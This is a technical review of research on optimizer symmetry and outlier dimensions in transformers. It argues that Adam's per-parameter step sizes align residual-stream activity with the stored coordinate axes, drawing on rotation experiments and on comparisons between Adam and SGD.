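Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Rotating the input or the output of a matrix doesn't change them, so Muon is equivariant under such rotations. It is not equivariant under rotations that mix arbitrary entries of a matrix, whereas gradient descent and scalar-Adam are equivariant under any rotation of the parameters. Changing the axes of the residual stream requires only rotations of a matrix's inputs or outputs.

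According to Singh, an optimizer that uses only the current gradient matrix G is equivariant if and only if its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any function that returns a matrix. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between the rows of G, and rotating the columns' axes leaves these unchanged. A rule that applies one fixed nonlinear function to every entry, such as taking the sign, taking the square root or clipping, never has this form.

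To examine the transition between Adam and scalar-Adam, Singh defined a family of optimizers called Adam-p. If s is the square root of the average of v̂ over all parameters, the denominator of the step is

(√v̂ + ε)ᵖ (s + ε)¹⁻ᵖ.

With p = 1 this is Adam, and with p = 0 it is scalar-Adam, apart from negligible differences due to ε. For the gradient (3, 1), s is √5, or about 2.24. The first step is (1, 1) for p = 1, (1.16, 0.67) for p = 0.5 and, for p = 0, (1.34, 0.45), which is parallel to the gradient.

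Singh tested the family on recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. From a small starting point, gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, which the task requires. At a fixed learning rate, the error relative to the hidden matrix fell from 0.576 for Adam to 0.201 for scalar-Adam, and it fell steadily as p decreased.

Only part of this improvement is due to equivariance. Singh also tried a version of Adam that shares one second moment within each row of U and V, which makes it equivariant but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, compared with 0.570 for Adam at its best learning rate, so Singh attributes about 30 percent of Adam's disadvantage to the broken symmetry and the rest to unequal step sizes. Equivariance makes the result independent of the axes but does not guarantee a low error. Another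 equivariant method Singh designed reached an error of 0.61, worse than Adam.

The most direct evidence about transformers comes from pairs of models that Singh calls twins. Attention scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh copied a transformer with two layers and four heads, applied such a rotation to every head of the copy, and trained both models on addition modulo 47 with the same data in the same order. To show how much tiny errors alone would make two runs diverge, Singh also trained a copy with no rotation but with a random perturbation of about 10⁻⁷ in its weights.

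After one step under Adam, the rotated twins differed about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products was 56 percent of the size of the matrix. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins drifted apart no more than the perturbed pair did. Under Muon, the rotated twins separated later in training, but so did the perturbed pair, which indicates numerical instability.

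The product W_QᵀW_K doesn't depend on the axes inside a head, so rotating one model could not remove the 56 percent gap. The two models compute attention differently. The experiment concerns the axes of queries and keys, not those of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had found no privileged basis for queries and keys in the architecture. The experiment confirms that Adam breaks a symmetry of the transformer architecture, but it provides no evidence about outliers.

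Different solutions can be equally good. Singh repeated the comparison with LoRA, which trains two small matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. With Adam, the twins again diverged at the first update, but their losses on new data in a text task stayed within 0.0008 nats of each other.

### Does Adam benefit from the stored axes?

If Adam trained equally well in any axes, the axes in which the parameters are stored would affect only where the activity ends up. Maes and colleagues tested whether it does by running Adam in rotated axes without changing the network itself. At each step they computed the gradient normally, rotated it, passed it to Adam, rotated the resulting update back and applied it to the weights. A full rotation of GPT-2's 124 million parameters would need a matrix with about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, so they divided the parameters randomly into groups of 768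 and applied the same random rotation to each group.

They compared rotations that mix different sets of weights:

| Scope | Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on GPT-2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all weights in the model | 16 percent slower |
| Layer-wise | weights in the same matrix | slower, but less than global |
| Input-wise | weights from the same input neuron | slower, but less than layer-wise |
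| Output-wise | weights to the same output neuron | no slowdown, slightly faster |

A global rotation slowed the training of a small vision transformer by 96 percent but had little effect on ResNet-50, an older type of image network for which SGD works well. Changing β₂ did not close the gap for GPT-2. The large experiments required too much compute to repeat with several random seeds, so small differences, such as the slight gain from output-wise rotation, are less certain than the overall pattern.

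Adam benefits from the stored axes of the parameters, at least in transformers, probably because gradients are very uneven along these axes. Over 1,000 batches at the end of training, the largest gradient entry in GPT-2 was 0.883 in the stored axes and 0.015 after a global rotation. The rotation mixes many weights and averages out their differences, so all second moments become similar and Adam behaves more like scalar-Adam. Running Adam in the stored axes does not fully explain this unevenness. In a model that Maes and colleagues trained with globally rotated Adam, the largest entry was still 0.220 in the stored axes, compared with 0.009 in the rotated ones.

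The axes of the residual stream seem to contribute little to this benefit. Changing them mixes the weights within each row of a reading matrix, which is an output-wise rotation, and output-wise rotations did not slow GPT-2 overall. The embeddings give clearer evidence. Rotating the whole embedding matrix slowed training more than doing the same to any other type of layer, but mixing only the weights of the same token caused no noticeable slowdown. Adam apparently needs separate step sizes for different tokens, perhaps because some are much more frequent than others, as Maes and colleagues suggest. It doesn't seem to need them for different coordinates of a token's embedding.

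The experiments suggest that Adam could train almost as fast without favoring the stream's stored axes, with two reservations. Value matrices also read from the stream, and for them an output-wise rotation was no less harmful than one that mixed the whole matrix. For matrices that write to the stream, changing its axes is an input-wise rotation. Input-wise rotations slowed training, although this result combines writing matrices with all the others.

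Adam can train a model faster in axes other than those in which its parameters are stored. When Maes and colleagues rotated each gradient matrix into axes derived from its singular vectors, updating the axes every 250 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation. The SOAP optimizer uses a related idea.

The axes can also affect what a network learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied this in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, using a small ReLU network that separates two classes of points in the plane. With the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After the data was rotated by about 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, and a worse one than gradient descent. Rotating the data is equivalent to rotating the weights of the first layer, so gradient descent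 learned a rotated version of its earlier line. DePavia and colleagues proved the effect for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of the current gradient, and observed it in experiments with Adam itself.

Zhang (2026) asked in *PolarAdamW* whether Muon works well because it is equivariant or because it equalizes singular values. The PolarAdamW optimizer separates the two properties by computing Adam's step entry by entry, then applying Muon's operation to the result. This equalizes the singular values but cannot restore the equivariance that Adam's step breaks. For a matrix with a single row, Muon's operation only rescales the row to length 1. In the example with gradient (3, 1), PolarAdamW would therefore step along (0.71, 0.71) in the stored axes but along (1, 0) if it worked in axes rotated by 45 degrees.

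Zhang trained a small vision transformer on four subsets of ImageNet, each with 100 classes. After 100 epochs, average test accuracy was 64.0 percent with AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay step), 71.5 percent with Muon and 73.5 percent with PolarAdamW. The order was the same in longer runs. But in networks that process three-dimensional point clouds and are designed so that rotating the input rotates the output accordingly, Muon beat PolarAdamW at all four sizes tested, and its lead grew with size.

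Zhang concludes that equivariance matters mainly where the architecture leaves the choice of axes open, and says the vision transformer's architecture does not. But this counts only freedom that comes from a symmetry built into the network, such as rotation of the point cloud. Singh's twins show that ordinary attention heads also leave a choice of axes. A more cautious reading is that breaking rotation symmetry need not reduce a transformer's accuracy. Even the Muon runs partly broke rotation symmetry, because Zhang used AdamW for the embeddings and normalization parameters with all three optimizers.

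### Optimizers that match a layer's symmetry

Before the debate about outliers, *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) modified Adam to be rotation equivariant for geometric problems, where the result should not depend on an object's orientation. Standard Adam violates this requirement because it treats x, y and z as unrelated numbers. VectorAdam instead shares information across the components of each vector.

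Several proposals from 2026 apply this principle to the individual parts of a language model. In *Symmetry-Compatible Matrix-Gradient Methods*, Lau and Su (2026) prove that an update is equivariant under rotations of both the inputs and the outputs of a matrix exactly when it keeps the matrix's singular directions and changes only its singular values. Muon meets this condition, and so does gradient descent, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Lau and Su add that entry-by-entry updates may still suit parameters whose coordinates have a fixed meaning.

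Embeddings need a different rule because only the columns of the matrix can be rotated freely. The columns are coordinates of the residual stream, but each row belongs to a token, and a mixture of the rows for "cat" and "seven" has no natural meaning. One solution is to divide each row of the update by its length. For example, the rows (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) both become (0.95, 0.32). A rare token with small gradients then moves as far as a common one, and each row keeps its direction whichever axes are used. This fits Maes and colleagues' finding that Adam's benefit in the embeddings comes from the differences between tokens.

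Lau and Su (2026) tested such rules in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* by training several language models, including ones modelled on Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B. Replacing AdamW with them for the embedding and output matrices lowered the final loss on new text in each case, modestly in the smaller model and more clearly in the larger one. They present this as evidence that the principle is useful, not that equivariant optimizers are always better.

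*Dead-Direction Conditioners*, by Shirodkar (2026), keeps Adam's separate step sizes but first splits the gradient into a part that changes what the network computes and a part that only moves the network between equivalent sets of weights. The method applies Adam to the first part in axes that rotate with the symmetry, and gives the second a single shared scale for each direction of the symmetry. In a language model trained long after it had fitted its data, the gap between the losses on new text and training text was 0.67 with this method and 5.88 with AdamW. The method covers rotations inside attention heads and the exchange of scale between normalization gains and the weights that follow them, but it does not cover rotations of the residual stream.

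## Experiments that trace the outliers to Adam

The symmetry argument leaves several possible causes of outlier dimensions, including per-coordinate gains, rounding and Adam. In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested the other main candidates besides Adam one at a time and found that none explained the outliers. They did not train a model without Adam, but several groups did in 2024, and the outliers largely disappeared.

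### The 2023 model and its outliers

The 2023 study used a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. Dettmers and colleagues had found outliers only inconsistently in models of this size, but outliers were frequent enough in this model to study. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded a magnitude of 6 on at least one test token, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

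The count alone is weak evidence of alignment, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis. It was far above 3 along the axes in which the activations are stored, but almost exactly 3 after they applied one fixed random rotation.

### Removing the per-coordinate gains

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single learned gain for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the original and still had outliers, with tails that were, if anything, heavier. So outliers can form without either of LayerNorm's two axis-dependent steps.

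The gains may still affect how large the outliers become. Kaul and colleagues made a similar change in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and the kurtosis fell from 230 with one gain per coordinate to 140 with a single gain. But He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis in a model whose normalization had no learned gains. The direction of the effect differs across the three studies, but strong outliers appeared without per-coordinate gains in all of them.

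### Rounding in a finished model

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested a different cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the available numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so adding 0.05 to 30 gives 30. A model could avoid such rounding losses by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, so training could favor features that align with the coordinate axes.

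Elhage and colleagues tested this on the model with a single gain. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. In exact arithmetic the rotated model computes the same function, so any change in its loss must come from rounding. Random rotations tended to raise the test loss above the original 3.02 nats, but by much less than the differences between models that start from different random weights. The axes in which the finished model is stored therefore give it almost no extra precision.

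Rounding could still have an effect during training. Gradients span many orders of magnitude, and small errors might accumulate over many steps in a way that favours single coordinates.

### Training with rotations inside the model

To test this possibility, Elhage and colleagues added random rotations to the model before training and kept them fixed. The rotations are applied to the activations whenever the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each rotation is next to a learned weight matrix that could undo it, so the model can represent the same functions as before.

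They trained two such models. In the shared-rotation model, a single rotation R stands between the stream and all the layers. A layer that reads with W and writes with U changes the stream x as follows:

x ← x + R U σ(W N(Rᵀx))

Here N is the normalization and σ stands for the rest of the layer, as before. Let z = Rᵀx be the vector that the layers receive. Multiplying both sides by Rᵀ gives

z ← z + U σ(W N(z)),

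which is the update of an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of z the computation basis. The layers do all their work in these axes, and the entries of their weight matrices refer to them. But the computer stores the stream, and adds up the layers' outputs, in the axes of x.

In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no two layers work in the same axes.

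Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline. The loss curves differed slightly at first and converged within about a billion tokens. The kurtosis differed much more:

| Model | In the stream's own axes | In the axes that an MLP layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | far above 3 (same axes) |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

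### Why a shared rotation only moves the outliers

The equation for z explains the shared-rotation result. The loss depends on W and U exactly as it does in an ordinary transformer, so Adam receives the same gradients and takes the same steps, and outliers form along the coordinates of z as usual.

In the stream, x = Rz, so the rotation spreads each outlier over all 1,280 coordinates, and the kurtosis there is about 3.

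In exact arithmetic, then, the shared-rotation model is the baseline described in different axes, so it had to have outliers in one set of axes or the other. The experiment separates two places where rounding could act. If rounding in the running sum caused the alignment, the outliers would lie along the coordinates of x, where the computer does the adding. They lie along the coordinates of z, so the cause must be in the layers or in the training of their weights.

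### Why independent rotations nearly remove them

With independent rotations, Adam still treats the axes of each weight matrix differently from other directions. But the axes of one matrix are random directions for all the others, so the layers no longer share a privileged basis.

Suppose each of 24 layers adds a value of 1 along one of its own axes. If the layers share their axes and all add to the same coordinate, that coordinate reaches 24. If each layer's axes are rotated independently, the 24 contributions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has a length of only about √24, or 4.9, and a typical magnitude of 0.14 in any one coordinate.

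Elhage and colleagues similarly concluded from the slightly raised kurtosis in early layers that a single layer can produce a small effect, but strong outliers require many layers that work in the same axes and reinforce one another.

Forcing each layer to use different axes did not change the loss. If a model needed single coordinates to keep large and small numbers apart, the loss should have risen. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as moderate evidence against the rounding hypothesis, and the location of the outliers in the shared-rotation model as strong evidence. They concluded that alignment with the stored axes is a side effect of training and that transformers do not need it.

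This conclusion applies to alignment, not to large values in general. The independent-rotations model may still have had a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

### What remained after the elimination

Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the axis-dependent operations that Elhage and colleagues knew of. They called their conclusion provisional, writing that they could not conclusively blame Adam and that some additional, unidentified mechanism might be involved. They also mentioned follow-up experiments that they had decided not to pursue.

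The reservation was reasonable because independent rotations affect every process that treats the entries of a weight matrix separately. Adam is one such process, and rounding of the weights and their gradients is another. The results therefore fit both an explanation based on Adam and one in which rounding inside the layers causes the alignment. Replacing Adam with SGD while keeping the same number format can separate these explanations.

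### Replacing Adam in language models

Kaul and colleagues trained four 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, each with a different optimizer, on 256-token sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. All four models had a single gain per normalization and no offsets in their linear layers. They also used softmax-1 in place of softmax. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator so that the attention weights can sum to less than 1, which means a head need not attend to any token when none is useful.

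SGD learned more slowly, so the researchers gave it eight times as many steps and a peak learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for Adam. The table gives per-token kurtosis.

| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

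The four runs distinguish the effect of scaling each parameter's step separately, as Adam and RMSProp do, from that of momentum. With momentum, per-parameter scaling raised the kurtosis from 5.0 to 140, a factor of 28. Without momentum, it raised the kurtosis from 3.2 to 70.5, a factor of 22. Momentum raised the kurtosis much less, by a factor of 2.0 with per-parameter scaling and 1.6 without it.

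Kaul and colleagues attribute outliers to the running averages of both the gradient (momentum) and its square (the second moment). In their results, the second moment seems to matter far more. This agrees with the symmetry argument, in which momentum preserves equivariance and the second moment breaks it. Momentum may still strengthen an alignment that the second moment creates, but a factor of two between single runs is weak evidence for that.

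The kurtosis of 5.0 for SGD with momentum is small but somewhat higher than the theory predicts. If the model and the training satisfied every premise of the symmetry argument, the stream at each token would point in a random direction. With 768 coordinates, the kurtosis of a random direction typically differs from 3 by less than 0.2, so chance doesn't explain a value of 5.0. Something other than the optimizer must have slightly favoured the stored axes. Dropout on the residual stream or rounding could do so, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

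A smaller comparison used a 12-million-parameter transformer and TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories in simple English. Even a model this small can learn to write coherent stories from the dataset, so training with Adam takes less than 15 minutes on one modern GPU. During training, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100, and a few coordinates clearly stood out. When the same model was trained with SGD and momentum, the excess kurtosis stayed at about 0, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

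These results also tell against the possibility that rounding alone causes the outliers. If it did, they should appear with SGD as well.

### A comparison at the same speed

In both language-model experiments, SGD took many more steps than Adam. To avoid this difference, He and colleagues chose a simpler problem on which SGD learns about as fast as Adam. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. The network had a residual stream of 1,024 coordinates, six MLP layers and about 15 million parameters, but no attention. They trained it with each optimizer for 200 passes through the data, using the same batch size, and training accuracy rose at a similar rate.

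He et al. used their own kurtosis measure, which has a minimum of 1. It reached about 40 in individual layers with Adam, but it fell during training with SGD in the networks with normalization. Removing normalization lowered the kurtosis for both optimizers, but it was always higher with Adam.

The experiment removes the difference in training speed but is less similar to a language model. A kurtosis of 40 is also modest compared with the values above 1,000 that He and colleagues observed, using the same measure, in one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. In addition, outliers appeared in the image network only after the researchers whitened the images, transforming the inputs to have equal variance and no correlations. They point out that a transformer's token embeddings start in a similar state, because training begins with independent random vectors. The outliers in this network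 therefore depended on the input data as well as on Adam.

### Adam also affects the size of massive activations

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, made the same substitution in a study of the first token, where massive activations usually occur. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with 64 characters. Each sequence begins with a special start token, and most characters after it are random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous character. Three characters are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the character before the trigger. A model can predict most characters without attention but needs attention to predict the copies.

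The trained models attended to the start token whenever there was nothing to copy, making it what researchers call an attention sink. In models with at least three layers, the start token's residual-stream vector also became very long. With Adam, its length after the first layer grew linearly during training. With SGD, the start token was still an attention sink, but its vector did not become extremely long. Replacing softmax with ReLU in the attention layers also prevented the extreme length, so Adam alone was not enough to cause it.

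Guo and colleagues found the same linear growth across training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. This suggests that the artificial task reflects some of what happens in real models, but the researchers did not train a large language model with SGD.

Their result differs from the others because it concerns how large the activity becomes rather than whether it lies along a coordinate. The symmetry argument can't be used to predict this size.

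Adam may therefore contribute to extreme activations both by making certain directions of the stream very strong and by turning strong directions towards single coordinates. The kurtosis results mainly concern the second effect, although the largest activation magnitude in Kaul and colleagues' models also fell from 432 with Adam to 17.8 with SGD and momentum.

### Did SGD simply train too little?

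Outliers develop during training, so a model that has learned less could have fewer of them for that reason alone. This could explain the plain SGD result in the experiment by Kaul and colleagues, where SGD reached a perplexity of 33.4, much worse than Adam's 26.6.

It does not apply to SGD with momentum, which reached a perplexity of 25.3. Kaul and colleagues report that Adam had the lowest perplexity in this comparison, but their results show that SGD with momentum reached a lower one after training for longer. In the TinyStories experiment the two optimizers reached the same loss, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment they learned at a similar rate.

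In the TinyStories run, kurtosis stayed flat under SGD from beginning to end, which suggests that SGD's extra steps did not remove outliers that were present earlier. Kaul and colleagues also trained a model of the same design with Adam for 320,000 steps in their main experiments. It reached a perplexity of 22.7, and its kurtosis averaged 144 over all tokens after the first. The difference in kurtosis between Adam and SGD with momentum is thus about the same whether they are compared at similar perplexity or at an equal number of steps.

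Models trained with SGD and Adam could reach the same average loss by predicting different words well, so equal loss doesn't guarantee that they learned the same things. If the outliers supported some ability that only the Adam model had, they would result from what it learned rather than directly from its step sizes. None of these comparisons rules that out, but the 2023 models with independent rotations make it less likely, since they used Adam, performed as well as the baseline and had almost no alignment.

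### The size of the steps

Replacing Adam also changes how far the weights move. The learning rates of 0.2 and 0.001 can't be compared directly, because an SGD step is proportional to the gradient while an Adam step largely is not. But SGD needed 8 to 16 times as many steps, so it probably made less progress per step. He and colleagues found that smaller learning rates reduce outliers even with Adam, so small steps alone might explain SGD's low kurtosis.

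If the premises of the symmetry argument hold, SGD cannot favour the stored axes, even with larger steps, because the proof that gradient descent is equivariant works for any learning rate. The SGD runs therefore mainly test the other premises. A kurtosis close to 3 in these runs indicates that initialization, rounding and the rest of the setup do not produce strong alignment with those axes without Adam.

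Rounding could still produce the outliers in combination with Adam. Adam might make one direction of the stream very large without aligning it with a coordinate, and rounding might then turn that direction towards one. A model trained with SGD would still have no outliers, because it would have no large direction for the rounding to act on. The smaller activations in SGD-trained models are consistent with this explanation.

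Kaul and colleagues kept Adam and changed only the axes in which it works. This lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 with the usual learning rate and number of steps. Such experiments give stronger evidence than the SGD runs do that Adam's use of a separate step size for each parameter causes the alignment.

Grafting is another way to separate the size of a step from its direction. It combines the length of one optimizer's step with the direction of another's. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, used it to study why Adam trains language models faster than SGD with large batches. Combining Adam's direction with SGD's step length worked about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination worked only about as well as SGD. They compared perplexity, but measuring kurtosis would also be useful. If Adam's direction is responsible for the alignment, a model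 trained with SGD's direction and Adam's step length should have few or no outliers.

### Gains, attention and repeated runs

The models of Kaul and colleagues have a single gain, which makes the comparison cleaner, but most language models have a gain for each coordinate. The SGD results therefore don't establish that a standard transformer would have no outliers if it were trained without Adam.

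Softmax-1 similarly limits the conclusions because it greatly reduces heads' attention to the first token, which may already remove one source of extreme activations. Guo and colleagues used ordinary softmax and still found no extreme vector lengths with SGD, but they tested only a three-layer model on an artificial task.

Kaul and colleagues report one value for each optimizer, so it is unclear how much the kurtosis would vary between runs with different random weights. Such variation is unlikely to explain the difference between 140 and 5, especially since the TinyStories and CIFAR-10 comparisons show a difference in the same direction. It matters more for smaller differences, such as the one between Adam and RMSProp.

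The comparisons are sometimes cited for more than they show. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a training method to make models easier to store in few bits, describes the extreme magnitudes in trained models as mainly artifacts of optimization. Its evidence is that kurtosis is much lower with SGD and that outliers disappear after rotation. The SGD experiments support the view that a different optimizer can prevent outliers. Rotation is weaker evidence about magnitude, because it can remove outliers from the coordinates without shortening the underlying vector.

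Dettmers and colleagues found that setting outlier dimensions to zero severely damaged finished models. This is compatible with the SGD results, since the other weights of an Adam-trained model adapt to the outliers, and the model can then depend on them even if a different training method would have avoided them. For the same reason, switching to SGD late in training might not remove the outliers. Although SGD doesn't favour the stored axes, it has no tendency to undo an existing alignment with them.

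### Larger models trained with SGD

The largest SGD-trained language models with published outlier measurements appear to be those of Kaul and colleagues, which have only 130 million parameters. In their main experiments with Adam and ordinary softmax, the kurtosis for tokens after the first rose from 78 in a model with 60 million parameters to 352 in one with 1.4 billion. The slight alignment they found when training with SGD and momentum might also grow with model size.

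Until recently, a larger test seemed impractical because SGD trained transformers so slowly. In 2025, Srećković and colleagues showed that this slowness depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences used for each step. They trained a model with 410 million parameters for 500,000 steps with batches of 8 sequences, and one with 1 billion parameters for 850,000 steps with batches of 16. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam in both cases. They clipped the gradient by its global norm, which preserves equivariance, and used no weight decay.

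In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained models with batches as small as one sequence. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 30 million parameters, then tested their findings on models with up to 1.3 billion. At very small batch sizes, even SGD without momentum was competitive with Adam. They suggest that small batches call for small steps, and that a simple optimizer can predict the loss well enough over a small step.

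Both studies are about training performance, not outliers, but their methods make a much better comparison possible. Researchers could train the same billion-parameter model with Adam and with SGD, using the same data, batch size and number of steps, and reach a similar loss. Measuring the kurtosis of both models would remove the main weakness of the 2024 language-model experiments. The models would also need a single gain in each normalization to isolate the effect of the optimizer. A second pair with per-coordinate gains could then show whether the result holds for standard transformers.

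Such a test would have to use SGD for all parameters, and some runs described as SGD training do not. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes two SGD runs with a 130-million-parameter model to study training stability, but SGD trains only the attention and MLP matrices, and AdamW trains the rest. If the rest includes the embeddings, as is common in such setups, they could still introduce alignment with the stored axes, because they write directly to the residual stream.

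## How per-parameter step sizes can make one coordinate grow

The training experiments suggest that Adam's separate step sizes cause outlier dimensions, but they don't show how the step sizes make a few coordinates so much larger than the rest. In an online comment, Diego Caples wrote that Adam collects statistics for each coordinate and that this "somehow" makes features align with the coordinates. Research so far explains how large the activations are better than it explains why they concentrate in single coordinates.

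### A sign step changes every coordinate equally

The simplest description of Adam is sign descent, which moves each weight by the learning rate in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to this rule when both decay rates and epsilon are zero, as Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*. The second moment v is then the square of the current gradient g, so dividing g by √v leaves only its sign.

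Consider a matrix U that writes to the residual stream. At one token, let h be the layer's inner vector and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. The layer adds Uh to the stream, so the gradient of U is the rank-one matrix δhᵀ, with entries δᵢhⱼ. If the layer receives the same h again after one training step, its output has changed by

- gradient descent: −η (Σⱼ hⱼ²) δ
- sign descent: −η (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) sign(δ)

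For h = (2, 1) and δ = (3, −1, 0.1), gradient descent changes the output by −η(15, −5, 0.5) and sign descent changes it by −η(3, −3, 3). When the gradient is rank-one, as it is here, sign descent moves every coordinate of the stream by the same amount, so no coordinate stands out. If about half of the coordinates increase and half decrease, the change has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

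The gradient of a real batch is a sum of rank-one matrices from many tokens. Its rows can have different sign patterns, so the coordinates can respond differently. Suppose h has 3,072 entries of size 1. If the signs in one row of the gradient all match those of h, the contributions add up and that coordinate moves by 3,072η. If the signs in a row are unrelated to h, most contributions cancel and the coordinate moves by only about 55η. A sign step could therefore move a few coordinates much further than the rest, if only their rows closely match the signs of h. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a measurement of real gradients.

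Sign descent is also an incomplete description of Adam. In the language tasks that Kunstner and colleagues studied, it came close to Adam when each step used the whole training set, but with small batches it could be worse than SGD. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared the methods on models with 160 million parameters. Sign descent with momentum closed 96 percent of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam reached the same perplexity with three quarters as much training. Both studies concern training performance, not outliers. They suggest that Adam's handling of noisy gradients matters, and this could also make some coordinates grow more than others.

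### Consistent gradients and noisy ones

Orvieto and Gower show that if the two decay rates are equal, and epsilon and the bias corrections are left out, the size of Adam's step is

η / √(1 + σ²/m²),

where m is the running average of the gradient and σ² is a running estimate of its variance. A weight with a constant gradient takes full steps of η. If the noise is as large as the average, the step is 0.71η, and if it is ten times as large, the step is 0.10η.

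Even pure noise produces sizeable steps. For independent, zero-mean gradients and β₁ = 0.9, the typical size of m is √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23 times √v. But these steps keep changing sign and largely cancel. After 10,000 steps at a fixed learning rate η, a weight with a constant gradient has moved by 10,000η, while a weight whose gradient is pure noise has typically moved by about 100η. A weight whose average gradient is a tenth of its noise drifts by about 1,000η.

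*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) describes the same combination. Momentum accumulates a weak but persistent bias in the gradient's sign, and dividing by √v suppresses variation that has no consistent direction. It uses these two effects to explain a slow drift of a transformer's weights under AdamW, not the growth of individual residual stream coordinates.

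SGD and Adam both accumulate consistent gradients, but Adam also takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are noisy relative to their average. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 1, but the noise is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. SGD moves both equally on average, along the diagonal between their axes. Adam moves the first by about 1.0η per step and the second by about 0.1η, where η is the learning rate, so the drift turns towards the first axis.

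This could concentrate activity in a few coordinates, but only if their gradients are much more consistent than those of the others. At the start of training, all coordinates of a wide stream have similar statistics, and the small random differences between them would not be enough unless some process amplified them.

### How layers could reinforce one another

Elhage and colleagues concluded that layers with shared axes reinforce one another, because the model with independent rotations had almost no outliers. They did not establish how this happens, so the following account is an inference from the architecture and Adam's update rule.

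Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, so part of the gradient at a stream coordinate passes back unchanged to all earlier layers. If this gradient keeps the same sign over many batches, those layers receive similar signals. Adam then changes the weights that write to this coordinate by nearly the full learning rate at each step, and the changes from all these layers add up in the stream.

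The layers that read the coordinate can strengthen the effect. The gradient of a reading weight is the coordinate's normalized value multiplied by a gradient inside the layer. If the coordinate has the same sign at most tokens, it causes few sign changes in this product, so its reading weights are more likely to grow steadily. Larger reading weights send a stronger gradient back to the coordinate, which can make the gradients of the writing weights more consistent. As this process repeats, a small early advantage could grow.

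Similar feedback can occur under SGD, but along any direction of the stream. Adam's separate step sizes would align it with the stored coordinates. Researchers could test this account by measuring how consistent each coordinate's gradients are before outliers appear, then checking whether the coordinates with the most consistent gradients later become the largest.

Massive activations seem to need less coordination between layers. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they appear in early layers of a small GPT model and of Pythia-160M, and the residual stream then carries them forward. In ResNet18, an image network, they grow gradually across layers. Without residual connections, massive activations still form in early layers but mostly don't reach later ones.

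Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the MLP output to zero in either of the first two layers removed the extreme length of the first token's vector, while removing any other single layer did not. Many small additions more plausibly explain outlier dimensions, whose number increased through the layers of the 2023 model.

### The growth of kurtosis, term by term

He and colleagues took a more direct approach by measuring how each training step changes the kurtosis. Suppose a step changes a stream value from x to x + Δ, where Δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The fourth power then changes by

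(x + Δ)⁴ − x⁴ = 4x³Δ + 6x²Δ² + 4xΔ³ + Δ⁴.

He and colleagues apply the same expansion to the fourth moment in their measure, which first averages squares over tokens. For tokens α and β and coordinate j, the linear and quadratic terms are

- u₄,₁ = Σⱼ Σ_α Σ_β 4 Δ_αj X_αj X_βj²
- u₄,₂ = Σⱼ Σ_α Σ_β (2 Δ_αj² X_βj² + 4 Δ_αj X_αj Δ_βj X_βj)

The linear term can be positive or negative, but the quadratic term can't be negative. For a value of 30 and a change of 0.1, the linear term is 10,800 and the quadratic term is only 54. If the next change is −0.1, the linear terms nearly cancel while the quadratic terms add up, so the quadratic terms can dominate over many steps.

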